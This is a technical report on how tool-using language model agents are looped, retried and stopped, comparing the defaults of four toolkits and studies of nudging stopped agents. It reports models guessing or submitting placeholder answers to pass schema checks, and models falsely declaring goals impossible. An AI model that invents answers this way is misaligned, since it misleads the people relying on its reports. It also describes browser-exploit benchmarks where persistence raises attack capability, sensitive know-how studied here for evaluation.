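# Retries, reminders and stopping rules in tool-using language model agents

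## How an agent loop works and where its answer can be lost

A language model only produces text. To look something up or edit a file, it needs a second program that reads its output, carries out the requested action and feeds the result back. Engineers call this program the harness, or scaffold, and the model and harness together form a language model agent. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines a harness by what it controls: what the model sees, which tools it may call, when validation runs, how the system recovers from failures and when execution may stop. The word can also refer to an evaluation harness, a program that scores a system's output afterwards. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) distinguishes the two by timing, since an agent harness acts while the task is still running.

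Many agents must end with a structured output, an answer in a machine-readable format with prescribed fields, which another program may use without a person seeing it. Whether the agent produces a usable answer depends partly on the model and partly on rules in the harness, such as how often it repeats a failed call or what it sends when the model stops early. In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, a catalogue of such rules based on building one desktop harness and trying ten others, Joshi (2026) observes that builders make most of these decisions in code and rarely document them.

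### The loop

The harness keeps a message history, which starts with some instructions and the user's question. With each request, the harness sends the model the whole history and a list of tool definitions. In OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, a definition consists mainly of a name, a description of when and how to use the tool, and a schema for its arguments. A schema formally describes which fields an object must have and which values they may take. The object is usually in JSON, a plain-text format of named fields and values. The model never receives the tool's code. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, it gets the schema and, later, whatever result the harness returns.

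The model's response may contain text, one or more tool calls, or both. A tool call names a function, supplies arguments and carries an identifier. The harness runs the function, adds the output to the history under the same identifier, and sends the longer history back. The identifier matters because one response can contain several calls, and these may finish out of order. In outline:

```
messages = [instructions, question]
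repeat at most MAX_TURNS times:
    response = model(messages, tool_definitions)
    add response to messages
    if response contains no tool call:
        return validate(response.text, answer_schema)
    for each call in response.tool_calls:
        result = run_tool(call.name, call.arguments)
        add result, labelled with call.id, to messages
return "no answer: turn limit reached"
```

The core of this loop follows the minimal loop in *Custom Agents*, part of the documentation for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's framework for testing models. That minimal loop has no turn limit of its own and runs until a response contains no tool call. This report adds the turn limit and the validation step, in which ordinary code checks the output against its schema.

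In this report, a turn is one model response together with the tool calls it triggers. GitHub's *The agent loop*, which documents the company's command-line coding agent, counts turns the same way. Joshi instead uses "turn" for the entire run and "step" for a single pass through the loop, and the turn cap in Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* counts only responses that contain tool calls. A limit of 20 turns can therefore mean different things in different systems.

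### From parsed text to native tool calls

The pattern goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Princeton and Google. The researchers prompted a Google model, PaLM-540B, with a few hand-written examples that alternate between a line of reasoning, an action and an observation. For questions about Wikipedia, the model had three plain-text actions: search for a page, look up a string on it, and finish with an answer. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need two or more passages, the researchers capped runs at seven steps because more steps did not help. Only 0.84% of the runs that ended correctly took all seven.

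On that test, the loop alone answered 27.4% of questions correctly, against 29.4% for the same model reasoning without tools. The best prompting result, 35.1%, came from falling back on a majority vote over 21 tool-free attempts when the loop produced no answer within its seven steps. The researchers also read 50 failed runs by hand. The search had returned nothing useful in 23% of them, and 47% contained reasoning errors, a category that includes runs stuck repeating earlier thoughts and actions.

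When a model writes its actions as text, the developer's code has to find them in that text. Anthropic's *Legacy tool use* describes a format, since retired, in which developers described each tool in the prompt and the model wrote its call between tags. The developer's code stopped generation at the closing tag and extracted the arguments. Anthropic advised against offering more than three to five tools this way. In June 2023, OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* announced models fine-tuned to detect when a request needs a function and to respond with JSON matching that function's signature. Willison's blog note on the announcement, *OpenAI*, described the feature as in effect the ReAct pattern with models trained to execute it.

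With native tool calling, the harness doesn't have to extract actions from prose. But in the loop above, the final answer still arrives as text that has to be parsed. Some harnesses avoid this with a submit tool, whose only purpose is to submit the answer and end the run. ReAct's "finish" action was an early version.

### One run from question to answer

Take an invented firm, Halvorsen Instruments, and an agent that has to report its founding year. The answer must fit this schema:

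```
{"type": "object",
 "properties": {"answer": {"type": "string"},
                "year":   {"type": "integer"},
                "source": {"type": "string"}},
 "required": ["answer", "year", "source"]}
```

The agent has two tools, `search` and `open_page`. In the first turn the model returns a call to `search` with the query "Halvorsen Instruments history", and the harness appends three page titles with short extracts. In the second turn the model calls `open_page` on the firm's own history page. The harness appends the full text, which mentions a workshop that Nils Halvorsen opened in 1921 and a limited company that he registered in 1934. The third response contains no tool call, only this:

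```
{"answer": "The founding year is 1921.",
 "year": 1921,
 "source": "Halvorsen Instruments, company history page"}
```

The harness parses the text as JSON, confirms that all three fields are present and correctly typed, and returns the object. The run took three turns and two tool calls. The third request included the whole history page, though only two of its sentences mattered. This is why long searches get expensive and eventually fill the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once.

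### Where the same run can fail

Suppose the server behind the history page is down. If `run_tool` raises an exception and nothing catches it, the run crashes in its second turn. In Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, the harness instead returns the error message as the call's result, with a flag marking it as an error. The model can then try one of the other two search results. Strands Agents' *Agent Loop*, the documentation of another agent toolkit, describes the same approach.

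The call itself may be malformed. For example, the model might call `open_page` without naming a page. The harness can catch this by checking the arguments against the tool's schema before it runs anything. Here too, the harness usually returns an error message in place of a result. According to Anthropic, its models make two or three corrected attempts before apologising to the user. The apology contains no tool call, so the loop in the pseudocode treats it as the final answer and passes it to the validator.

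A response with neither a call nor an answer causes the same confusion, even without a preceding error. The model may write "I will now open the company's history page" and stop there, or return nothing at all. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* describes empty responses of two or three tokens, typically just after a tool result. It says one common cause is harness code that adds a line of user text after every result, because the model picks up the pattern and ends its turn where that text would come next. Sending the same history again does not help. Anthropic suggests fixing the message structure first and then, as a last resort, sending a nudge, which is a new message asking the model to continue. These responses can end a run early because the loop treats the absence of a tool call as a sign that the task is complete, when a call can be absent for many reasons.

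The model may also find 1921 but format the answer incorrectly. It could put a sentence before the opening brace, which makes the text unparseable, leave out the source, or give the year as the string `"1921"` where the schema requires an integer. How often this happens varies widely between models. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 models a source text, a question and a schema, and asked for a matching JSON object. On 5,000 text records, six models never produced unparseable output, while OpenAI's small open model GPT-OSS-20B produced it 659 times.

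A budget, meaning any limit on turns, tool calls, tokens, time or money, can run out before the model answers. With `MAX_TURNS` set to two, the loop ends just after the harness appends the history page. The evidence, the sentence about 1921, is already in the message history, but the harness sends no further request, so the run reports failure.

Finally, the object may be valid but contain the wrong year. If the model picks the 1934 registration, the output parses, every field has the right type, and the harness returns it just as it would have returned 1921. In the benchmark by Singh and colleagues, GPT-5.4 passed the schema check on 99.97% of text records, but only 48.6% of its objects were scored as fully correct. The 48.6% figure probably overstates the problem because scoring required exact matches, so "United States" counted as wrong where the reference had "American". An example schema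 in the paper also includes a free-text "reasoning" field, which few models would reproduce word for word. When values were scored individually, 82.5% of the same model's values matched exactly. The benchmark has other limits, since Singh and colleagues' company has a model in the ranking, and the test involved no agent loop because every model received the relevant text up front. Still, about one value in six did not match even when scored individually, so passing a schema check is not good evidence of accuracy.

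### Delivered, valid, correct

These failures are easier to keep apart with three separate questions about a finished run. Was an answer delivered, that is, did the run end with an attempt at the question and not with an apology, an announcement or nothing? Does the answer fit the schema, so that validation accepts it as it stands? And is it correct? For the founding-year run the outcomes look like this:

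| How the run ends | Delivered | Fits the schema | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash on the failed page request | no | – | – |
| Announcement of a next step, with no call | no | – | – |
| Turn limit reached after the second turn | no | – | – |
| A plain sentence giving 1921 | yes | no | yes |
| An object with the year as the string "1921" | yes | no | yes |
| A valid object with 1934 | yes | yes | no |
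| A valid object with 1921 and a page the agent never opened | yes | yes | year only |
| A valid object with 1921 and the right page | yes | yes | yes |

An answer can be correct without fitting the schema, so validity and correctness are separate questions. Merging them into one score can hide the effect of a change to the harness. Suppose 100 runs deliver 90 answers, of which 81 pass validation and 54 of those are correct. Accuracy is then 54% over all runs and 67% over valid answers. If the harness then starts nudging stalled runs and gains eight more valid answers, two of them correct, accuracy rises to 56% over all runs but falls to 63% over valid answers. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful a wrong year is compared with a missing one. *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows* (2026) recommends that developers report validity, accuracy and the rate of valid but wrong answers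 separately. It cites measurements in which strict schema enforcement raised validity but also produced more answers that were valid but wrong.

Correctness is the hardest of the three to measure because it needs a reference from outside the run. Of the failed ReAct runs that Yao and colleagues read, 29% had reached the right answer in words that did not match the stored label. The founding year in the run above presents a similar problem. A grader with 1934 in its answer key would mark the run wrong, but whether the agent made a mistake depends on what "founded" means.

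### What brings a run to an end

The model can end a run by returning a stop response (one with no tool call) or by calling a submit tool. A limit can end it, whatever state the work is in. A check can also end it. For example, the harness might test each response and finish as soon as it finds a valid object whose source matches a page the agent opened. UK AISI lists such a stopping condition among the common extensions of the basic loop. The same check can also keep a run going when the model has stopped but the object fails.

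When the model stops on its own, that is only weak evidence that the task is complete. For this reason, GitHub's agent uses two separate events. It always emits one when the loop ends, and emits the other only if the model explicitly marks the task as done, although this still records only the model's own judgment. When a limit stops the loop, the stop doesn't show whether the model was close to an answer. A check shows only that the answer meets the condition tested, so a schema check would accept 1934 as long as it had the right format, even if it were the wrong answer.

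A response cut off by a limit can also look as if the model had finished. If a response reaches its maximum length in the middle of a sentence, it contains no tool call, so a simple loop treats the fragment as the answer unless it also checks the stop reason that the provider sends with each response. Joshi proposes that a harness record exactly one reason for the end of every run. He found a related fault in the harness behind the catalogue, which displayed and stored a partial reply as complete when the provider's stream closed without giving a reason. This kind of truncation is easier to detect in a JSON object, which fails to parse without its closing brace.

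## How four agent toolkits end a run

Developers can take the agent loop from a toolkit, a library that also handles tool calls and sets default rules, including when a run is finished. UK AISI's Inspect ends a run when the model calls a submit tool. Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK, which packages the loop of the coding agent Claude Code for use in other programs, stops at the first response without a tool call. Pydantic AI, a Python library, and Vercel's AI SDK, a TypeScript library, do the same unless the developer sets a stricter rule.

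The rules change quickly. Pydantic's *Retries* described eight kinds of retry in November 2026, where Pydantic had listed five in September.

### Inspect waits for a submit call

Inspect includes an agent called `react()`, named after the ReAct paper. Its default instructions tell the model to call a tool named `submit()` once it has an answer. UK AISI's *ReAct Agent* gives two reasons for this design. The run can continue if the model announces its next tool call without making it, and the harness can reject a submitted answer and give the model another try.

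When a response contains no tool call, `react()` sends the model a nudge. By default, this is a request to take the next step using its best judgement, or to call `submit()` with its final answer if it believes it has completed the task. The message covers both cases because a response without a tool call doesn't show whether the model stalled in the middle of the search or only omitted the final call.

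Developers can change this behaviour with the `on_continue` setting, which takes a string or a function. According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.agent* code reference, `react()` calls such a function on every pass through the loop, even when the model is working normally.

| `on_continue` | After a response with a tool call | After a stop response |
|---|---|---|
| not set | continues, adds nothing | sends the default nudge |
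| a string | continues, adds nothing | sends that string |
| a function that returns a string | sends that string | sends that string |
| a function that returns `True` | continues, adds nothing | continues, adds nothing |
| a function that returns `False` | ends the run | ends the run |
| a function that returns a new agent state | continues from that state | continues from that state |

The difference between a string and a function that returns the same string is easy to miss. The function version adds user text after every tool result, which is the pattern that Anthropic blames for empty responses from its own models. A function should therefore look for tool calls first. It can also limit the number of nudges, as in this sketch:

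```
NUDGE = "Call submit() with your answer, or continue the search."

async def continue_or_stop(state):
    if state.output.message.tool_calls:
        return True                      # working normally: add nothing
    sent = sum(m.text == NUDGE for m in state.messages)
    return NUDGE if sent < 3 else False  # three nudges, then end the run
```

Without such a limit, the harness keeps nudging a model that keeps announcing its next step. `react()` has no setting for a maximum number of turns. Developers set limits on messages, tokens, time or cost when they run the agent, and what happens when it hits one depends on how they run it. If the agent is the main solver of a test, Inspect stops it and scores the work so far. If another agent called it as a tool, the calling agent gets an error message. A full context window also ends the run by default. Developers can instead have Inspect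 drop about 30% of the conversation and continue, but UK AISI warns that a message limit may then never trigger, because the harness keeps deleting old messages.

Setting `submit=False` removes the submit tool. The agent then stops at its first response without a tool call, unless the developer supplies an `on_continue` function that keeps it running.

### Attempts change what a test measures

By default, Inspect ends the run at the first submission. With `attempts=3`, it runs the task's own scorer on each submission. If the scorer doesn't mark the answer correct, Inspect reports this to the model in a message and lets it continue, up to three submissions in all. Developers can write this message themselves or generate it from the submission, so it can contain more than the word "incorrect".

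The answer key gives 1921 for the Halvorsen question. The agent submits 1934, learns that this is wrong, and submits the only other year on the history page. Inspect records a correct answer, although the agent would have reported the wrong year without that feedback. The effect is largest when there are few possible answers. On a question with four options, random guessing succeeds 25% of the time with one attempt and 75% of the time with three, if the guesser never repeats a rejected option.

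UK AISI defends the feature as a good model of some kinds of work, such as an engineer trying several fixes for a bug and running the tests after each. That seems right where the agent will have the same feedback in real use. UK AISI's example is a security exercise in which the agent has to find a hidden string. Guessing the string is close to impossible, so extra attempts barely improve the agent's chance of passing by guesswork. But nobody tells a deployed research agent that an answer such as 1934 is wrong. For that kind of agent, a three-attempt score measures performance the user will never get, and it isn't comparable with a one-attempt score.

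Inspect has a separate setting for refusals. With `retry_refusals=3`, it repeats a request up to three times if a content filter blocks the response, without giving the model any feedback on its answer. It does this because a request near the filter's threshold may pass on another try.

### The Claude Agent SDK ends at a stop response

In the Claude Agent SDK, a run ends when the model responds without a tool call, and the text of that response becomes the result. The SDK also has caps on turns and on spending in dollars, but both are off by default. Anthropic considers running without caps acceptable for narrow tasks but recommends a budget for agents in production, since a request like "improve this codebase" has no obvious end.

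The spending cap covers subagents, which are agents that the main agent starts for parts of the task. Once spending reaches the cap, the agent can't start new subagents, and the SDK stops any that are running in the background. The turn cap, `max_turns`, doesn't limit the total number of turns in a long interactive session, because the count can restart. If a user's message is waiting when the agent hits the cap, the SDK resets the count to zero and starts work on that message.

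Each run closes with a result message whose `subtype` field records why the loop ended:

- `success`: the model returned a stop response.
- `error_max_turns`: the run hit the turn cap.
- `error_max_budget_usd`: the run hit the spending cap.
- `error_max_structured_output_retries`: the run produced no valid structured output within the retry limit.
- `error_during_execution`: something interrupted the loop, such as a failed request to the model.

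Separate errors are useful because each calls for a different response. A run that hit the turn cap may only need more turns, and the developer can resume the session with a higher cap and its full history. The Halvorsen agent, for example, wouldn't have to find the history page again if it had already opened it. A schema failure is more likely to need a simpler schema or a clearer prompt.

Only the `success` subtype includes result text, so a program has to check the subtype before it reads the answer. When a run started with a single query fails, the SDK delivers the error result and then raises an exception, so a program that handles the error result but doesn't catch the exception will still crash.

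Anthropic defines `success` to mean that Claude finished the task normally, but the loop checks only for a stop response. Refusals have no subtype, so the developer has to check for them in a second field, `stop_reason`, which also shows whether the final response hit its length limit.

The requirements for a successful run are stricter when the developer supplies a schema. According to Anthropic's *Get structured output from agents*, the SDK validates the output against the schema and prompts the model again if it doesn't match. If the retries run out, the caller gets the schema error and no data. Anthropic attributes these failures mostly to ambiguous tasks and schemas that are too complex for the task, and advises making a field optional if the agent may not find the information for it.

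In its first example, which resembles the Halvorsen task, the agent has to return a company's name, founding year and headquarters, and the schema requires only the name. An agent that can't find the year can leave it out and still pass validation, but so can an agent that never looked for it. The schema in the Halvorsen run requires a year, so an agent that can't find one has to fail or invent it.

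### Pydantic AI and its retry budgets

A Pydantic AI run ends when the model returns one of the output types that the developer declared. If the developer declared none, or allowed plain text, any plain text response ends the run. Otherwise, according to Pydantic's *Output*, the library forces the model to return structured data. By default it does this with an output tool whose arguments are the fields of the schema, so the output tool is a submit tool with built-in validation.

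A model can call the output tool and another tool in the same response. Suppose the Halvorsen agent submits 1921 and also asks to open a second page. By default, Pydantic AI still opens the page, then ends the run with the submitted answer. But if the page request fails with an error that the model is asked to correct, the library sets the answer aside and sends the error back to the model, since the answer may have depended on the failed call. Under the `early` setting, the library ends the run as soon as it has the valid answer, without opening the page.

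Pydantic AI keeps separate budgets for correcting tool calls and for correcting the final output. Each allows one retry by default, or two attempts in total. If either budget is used up, the run ends with an exception and no answer.

The tool budget limits only consecutive failures of the same tool, because each tool has its own counter and a success resets it. With a budget of one, `open_page` can alternate between failing and working for the whole run without using up the budget. When the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, the library starts a counter under the invented name, so a model that invents a new name each time always has a retry left. The general limit on model requests eventually stops such a run. Pydantic sets this limit to 50 by default, and a run that reaches it also raises an exception instead of returning a result.

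In Pydantic AI, each output tool has its own retry limit, while text answers and responses that contain nothing usable share one output budget for the whole run. An empty response normally uses up a retry, but Pydantic AI accepts it as the answer if the developer has declared "no value" as an acceptable output. It does this because some models finish their work in a tool call and then have nothing to add, and a retry would push them into writing filler.

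### How retries multiply

The model sees its own corrections. It doesn't see the retries further down, where software repeats a network request that failed because of a rate limit, a dropped connection or a server error. Several layers of software can do this, each unaware of the others, so their attempts multiply. Pydantic gives an upper bound of N × F × M × K on the network requests that one call to an agent can cause. Here is the bound for the Halvorsen run, with one correction of the final answer:

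| Factor | What it counts | Halvorsen run |
|---|---|---|
| N | requests to the model: the first, one after each tool call, and any corrections | 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 |
| F | attempts at each of those requests, such as one for each model in a fallback chain | 1 |
| M | attempts by the model provider's own client library | 3 |
| K | attempts by the network layer below that library | 1 |

The bound is 4 × 1 × 3 × 1 = 12 network requests. The 3 is the default in OpenAI's and Anthropic's client libraries, so the developer gets it without configuring anything. If the developer adds a network layer that tries each request twice, the bound rises to 24. Adding a backup model doubles it again, to 48.

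A run will almost never reach 48 attempts, because each of the four model requests would have to fail eleven times and succeed on the twelfth. In a complete outage, the first model request uses up its twelve attempts and the run ends there. The wait is the more practical problem. With a timeout of ten seconds per attempt, those twelve attempts can take two minutes, plus the pauses between them, before the program receives an error.

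The limit of 50 model requests doesn't cap the number of network attempts. With twelve attempts behind each request, 50 requests could mean 600 attempts. If the network layer makes three attempts and then reports a server error, Anthropic's client library treats the error as a new failure and starts again, so the same request goes out nine times over three rounds. Some programs also run on Temporal, which saves the progress of long jobs and retries failed steps without limit unless the developer sets a maximum. Pydantic recommends choosing one layer to handle retries and giving the others a single attempt.

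### The AI SDK stops after 20 steps

In Vercel's *Loop Control*, which calls a turn a step, the loop ends when the model finishes a response for any reason other than to call tools. It also ends when the model calls a tool that has no code to run or one that needs a person's approval. The developer can add stopping conditions through the `stopWhen` setting.

The default for `stopWhen` depends on which part of the SDK the developer uses. `ToolLoopAgent`, the standard agent, stops after 20 steps. The SDK logs a warning if this default cuts off a run that could have continued, but not if the developer set the limit, even to 20. `WorkflowAgent` has no default limit. The lower-level functions `generateText` and `streamText` stop after one step, so the Halvorsen agent would stop after its search, with three page titles and no answer.

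`stopWhen` accepts a step count, the name of a tool whose call should end the run, or the developer's own test. The SDK checks these conditions only after a step that produced tool results. They can end a run early but, unlike Inspect's `on_continue`, can't keep one going after a stop response. The loop takes another step after a stop response only if a message that the user sent during the run is waiting, and this feature is experimental.

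Stopping rules that check for text can end a run too early. One of Vercel's examples ends the run when the model has written "ANSWER:" anywhere in any step. A model that writes "I will give my ANSWER: after one more search" and then searches would meet that condition. Vercel's example of a hand-written loop stops as soon as a response contains any text. Models often write a sentence of explanation alongside a tool call, and that sentence would end the run before the model had read the result.

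For runs that must end in an explicit answer, Vercel describes a submit tool called `done`. The tool has no code, so calling it ends the loop, and the program reads the answer from the call's arguments. The developer combines it with a setting that makes the model call a tool at every step. The model then can't stop by writing text, so the program doesn't need a reminder for that case.

### "I will now submit"

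Suppose the Halvorsen agent has read the history page and found 1921. It then writes "I will now submit" and calls nothing. What happens next depends on the toolkit and how the developer set it up:

| Toolkit and set-up | What happens next | What the caller receives |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect, default | sends a nudge | the answer, once the model calls `submit()` |
| Inspect, `submit=False` | ends the run | the sentence |
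| Claude Agent SDK, no schema | ends the run | `success`, with the sentence as the result |
| Claude Agent SDK, with a schema | prompts again for matching output | a valid object or a schema error |
| Pydantic AI, text allowed | ends the run | the sentence |
| Pydantic AI, structured output only | asks again, once by default | a valid object or an exception |
| AI SDK, default | ends the run | the sentence |
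| AI SDK, `done` and compulsory tool calls | rules out a text-only response | the arguments of `done`, if the model calls it within the step limit |

Ending the run at the sentence is the simplest rule and adds no turns. It suits a chat assistant, where the last message is the answer and a person will notice if it isn't. In an automated pipeline, it produces the worst outcome in the table. The agent had the right year but delivered nothing, and the toolkit reported a normal finish. An exception would have been better, because the calling program could have tried again.

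The stricter set-ups recover some of these runs but take more turns, each of which sends the whole history again. They also put pressure on a model that stopped for a good reason. If the agent found no founding year and wrote "I could not find this," Inspect would by default prompt it to continue or submit, and a toolkit whose schema requires a year would reject the sentence as invalid. In both cases the easiest response is to guess, which replaces an accurate report of failure with a wrong answer that passes as valid.

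Developers can avoid this by giving the model a way to report failure. Several of Pydantic's examples declare two output types, one for the result and one for an explanation of why there isn't any. An agent with this choice can end its run properly without inventing a year. It can also give up too early, so developers have to specify in the instructions when it may give up. In one example, a database agent may report failure only if no change to its query would make the query work.

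### A search that never stops

The defaults also differ when the model keeps calling `search` and never tries to answer. The AI SDK's standard agent stops after 20 steps and logs its warning. Pydantic AI raises an exception at 50 model requests. Inspect has no default cap on turns, so the run continues until the context window fills up.

Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK has no default cap either. When the context window is nearly full, the SDK summarises the older messages to make room and carries on. This helps with long tasks, but it also removes the one limit that would otherwise have ended the search. The summary may also drop early instructions, including any about when to stop, so Anthropic advises developers to keep lasting rules in a separate file that the SDK resends with every request.

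## What happens when a stopped agent is told to continue

Telling a stopped agent to continue takes few tokens, but the turns that follow can use far more than the whole run up to that point. Inspect does this by default, while the other three toolkits usually accept the stop. Which rule is better depends on how often a stopped agent could have made more progress, which can't be determined from runs that end at the stop.

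Kang, Gwon and Park (2026), in *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, kept stopped agents running for up to 2,000 turns. They used the security benchmark from Lee and Brumley's *ExploitBench* (2026). Each of its 41 tasks gives the agent a known, patched flaw in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, and tests how far the agent gets in exploiting it. A program checks for 16 capabilities, ranging from reaching the faulty code to taking full control. The agent can submit any number of attempts and keeps credit for every capability it has shown, so extra turns can't lower its score.

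### Gains after the first stop

Kang and colleagues tested two open-weight models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiMo-V2.6-Pro. They first ran both under the benchmark's original rule, which ends a run at the first stop response or when the context window is full. No run reached the 2,000-turn limit. Each model had 123 runs, and a stop response ended 96.7% of DeepSeek's and 92.7% of MiMo's.

The modified harness answered stop responses with a reminder that the model hadn't used up its budget and a request to refine its approach and submit again. When the history reached 850,000 tokens, the model summarised it, and the harness started a new conversation from the task and the summary, with the agent's files still in place. The mean number of verified capabilities rose from 3.07 to 4.90 for DeepSeek and from 3.02 to 5.39 for MiMo.

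Because nudges and summaries were introduced together, these figures don't show the effect of nudges alone. Summaries alone would probably have made little difference, since only one of the 246 original runs ended with a full context window. But without summaries, a nudged run would have ended when its context window filled, so some of the gain may depend on summaries.

The gains also appear within single runs, so they aren't just due to the nudged runs starting better. Of the 116 DeepSeek runs that continued past a first stop response, 53 gained at least one more capability afterward, as did 22 of 41 MiMo runs. The model had therefore stopped too early in about half the runs, while continuing added nothing to the score in the rest.

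Most of the benefit came early. DeepSeek gained an average of 1.57 capabilities in turns 101–200 but only 0.04 in turns 501–600. Its stop responses, in which it declined to continue, rose from 1.0% of turns in the first period to 41.9% in the second. MiMo followed the same pattern with fewer stop responses.

### Stop bursts and premature verdicts

Kang and colleagues define a stop burst as at least four stop responses among the last 20. They examined the stretch from the first burst in a conversation to the next restart or the end of the run. DeepSeek made no further gains in 96.1% of these stretches, and MiMo made none in 99.6%. With other window sizes and thresholds, further gains still occurred in at most about 10% of stretches. This is partly because gains were rare late in a run anyway. Still, once a burst has begun, repeating the same nudge is unlikely to help.

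A summary can carry the decision to stop into a new conversation, so starting over from one may not break the pattern. In 82.9% of DeepSeek runs and 49.4% of MiMo runs, at least one summary contained a statement that some capability was impossible to achieve on the target. DeepSeek's next stop response came after 66 turns on average when the summary contained such a statement, and after 116 turns when it didn't. For MiMo, the averages were 81 and 109.

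Runs with a verdict also achieved the capability in question less often than runs without one (10.6% against 21.8% for DeepSeek, and 13.7% against 28.7% for MiMo). The comparison is uneven because it counts only successes after the verdict for runs with one, but successes at any point for the others. A model may also be more likely to call a goal impossible when it really is harder to reach. Kang and colleagues therefore describe an association, not a cause. But in 61 cases across the two models, the agent later achieved something that its summary had ruled out, so some verdicts were certainly wrong.

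The proposed remedy, SCoRe, changes both when summaries are made and what they contain. The harness restarts the agent from a summary both at 850,000 tokens and as soon as it detects a stop burst. When writing the summary, the model is instructed to move every claim that something is impossible into a separate section for unproven conclusions, and to write instead that it has not yet found a way to do it. Concrete evidence from failed attempts stays in the main part so that the agent doesn't have to repeat them.

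Kang and colleagues compared the methods on the 21 tasks on which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger model, had achieved full control. Coverage in the table is the share of the 16 capabilities achieved in at least one of three runs, averaged over the tasks. Full control counts as achieving all 16.

| Harness rule | DeepSeek, mean capabilities | DeepSeek, coverage | MiMo, mean capabilities | MiMo, coverage |
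|---|---|---|---|---|
| End at the first stop | 3.51 | 25.3% | 4.10 | 32.4% |
| Nudges and ordinary summaries | 5.95 | 49.1% | 6.38 | 53.3% |
| SCoRe | 6.65 | 51.8% | 7.62 | 67.0% |

Telling a stopped agent to continue made a larger difference than replacing ordinary summaries with SCoRe, especially for DeepSeek. It also raised DeepSeek's average cost per run from $0.21 to $3.36. SCoRe reduced that to $2.82, partly because the model spent 4.2% of its turns on stop responses instead of 32.6%.

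Restarting at stop bursts seems to matter more than the wording of the summary. DeepSeek's mean fell from 6.65 to 6.14 without the rewording and to 5.32 without the restarts at bursts. The last figure is below the 5.95 for ordinary summaries, so the rewording helped only with those restarts. SCoRe's advantage also disappeared when Kang and colleagues lowered the token threshold for summaries from 850,000 to 250,000. The harness then restarted the agent about as often under either method, mostly because of the history's length, and SCoRe scored 5.49 against 5.68 for ordinary summaries.

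A restart helps even less if it restores the whole conversation. *Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which several agents tried to speed up a piece of GPU code. The last improvement came after 231 million tokens, but the run continued to a billion. Of the final 1,500 sessions, 98% contained no tool calls. The agents kept declaring their solutions optimal despite prompts to continue and repeated restarts, because each restart resumed the conversation in which the agent had decided to stop.

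Zhang and colleagues instead built a harness that starts every session afresh with measured results from its own records. It lists attempts that ran without improvement separately from attempts that crashed, so a crash doesn't count as evidence against an idea. Kang and colleagues tried a cruder version, in which the agent lost its history at 850,000 tokens and kept only the exploit files that had already worked. DeepSeek averaged 5.17 capabilities that way, fewer than with ordinary summaries, so the discarded history had contained something useful.

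### Why a score at the first stop can be too low

MiMo's coverage on the same tasks was 32.4% or 67.0%, depending on what the harness did after a stop response. A test that ends at a stop response measures ability and persistence together, so a model that stops early looks less capable than it is.

This may explain why Claude Opus 4.7 solved seven of the 898 similar tasks in the *ExploitGym* (2026) benchmark, while the older Opus 4.6 solved 15. The newer model averaged 54 model calls per task, against 286 for the older one, and its logs showed that it often concluded early that a flaw wasn't exploitable. The test didn't include a nudge, so it is unknown whether one would have closed the gap.

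The score at the first stop is the right one for a developer who wants to know how an agent performs when left alone. It is too low for estimating how much harm a model could do, since anyone who wants more from the model can tell it to continue.

Adding nudges doesn't produce a neutral score either. Lee and Brumley had already tried them on nine models, with a budget of 300 turns. Their harness sent one message after a stop response, another after 50 turns without a submission, and a third when three quarters of the budget was used. The table shows how many of the 41 flaws each model reached at least the middle of the benchmark's five levels on, in at least one of three runs. Two other models never reached that level, with or without nudges.

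| Model | Flaws without nudges | Flaws with nudges | Mean cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13 | 22 | $51 → $67 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0 | 3 | $5 → $7 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 35 | 37 | $204 → $299 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 12 | $30 → $46 |
| GLM 5.1 | 3 | 3 | $6 → $7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 9 | $35 → $53 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16 | 8 | $28 → $20 |

Claude Mythos Preview reached the middle level on two more flaws, but full control on two fewer (16 instead of 18). Differences that small could be chance. Gemini's drop is too large to be chance, but about three times as many requests to the model failed, which ended runs early, so the nudges may have had little to do with the drop. Because the three messages were always active together, it is also unclear which of them helped GPT-5.5.

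Lee and Brumley report their main results separately from the scores agents reached after a message told them to continue. Some models follow such messages and others ignore them, so a combined score would partly measure whether a model follows the message. Lee and Brumley also advise against training models in a harness that sends these messages, since a model could learn to depend on them.

### Whether nudges produce bad answers

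ExploitBench verifies every capability by running the agent's code, so a model that is told to continue gets no credit for making something up. Most agents that answer questions have no such check.

In *Grading the Grader*, Zheng and Hsu (2026) studied nudges on questions whose answer is a single number. Their agent, LAMBDA, analyses data in conversation with a user and tends to end its responses with suggestions for next steps. Its first responses to 153 questions gave a gradable number only 55 times. The harness then sent up to two nudges asking for only the number, which raised the count to 149. The number of answers that an automatic grader accepted as correct rose much less, from 25 to 70. A human reviewer who read all the transcripts found 72 correct.

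The nudges produced 94 more gradable answers but only 45 more accepted ones. The agent may not have invented the rest, because some wrong answers were there before the nudge. In 16 of the 94 cases, the grader could already find an answer in the earlier text, and eight of those answers were wrong, which is about the same error rate as after the nudge. Repeating the original question in the nudge made no difference, which suggests that the agent still knew what to compute and needed only a reminder of the format. In the other 78 cases, the grader found no answer in the earlier text, and we can't tell from the totals whether the agent had already worked one out or guessed after the nudge.

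There is clearer evidence that pressure can produce an empty answer. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) found that models were most likely to submit the placeholder word "answer" when the prompt demanded an answer or a best guess. An object with that word in its text field would pass the Halvorsen schema's check on the field.

Nudging can also damage a correct answer. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) reports a test on reasoning models without tools, in which the researchers appended "Wait" to make a model think longer, whether or not its answer was right. The models that were working normally lost 1.1 to 2.5 percentage points of accuracy, and 9.3 in one case. These were small models answering in a single response, so the figures may not carry over to agents, but the risk applies to any harness that can't distinguish a finished answer from an unfinished one.

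### How many nudges to send

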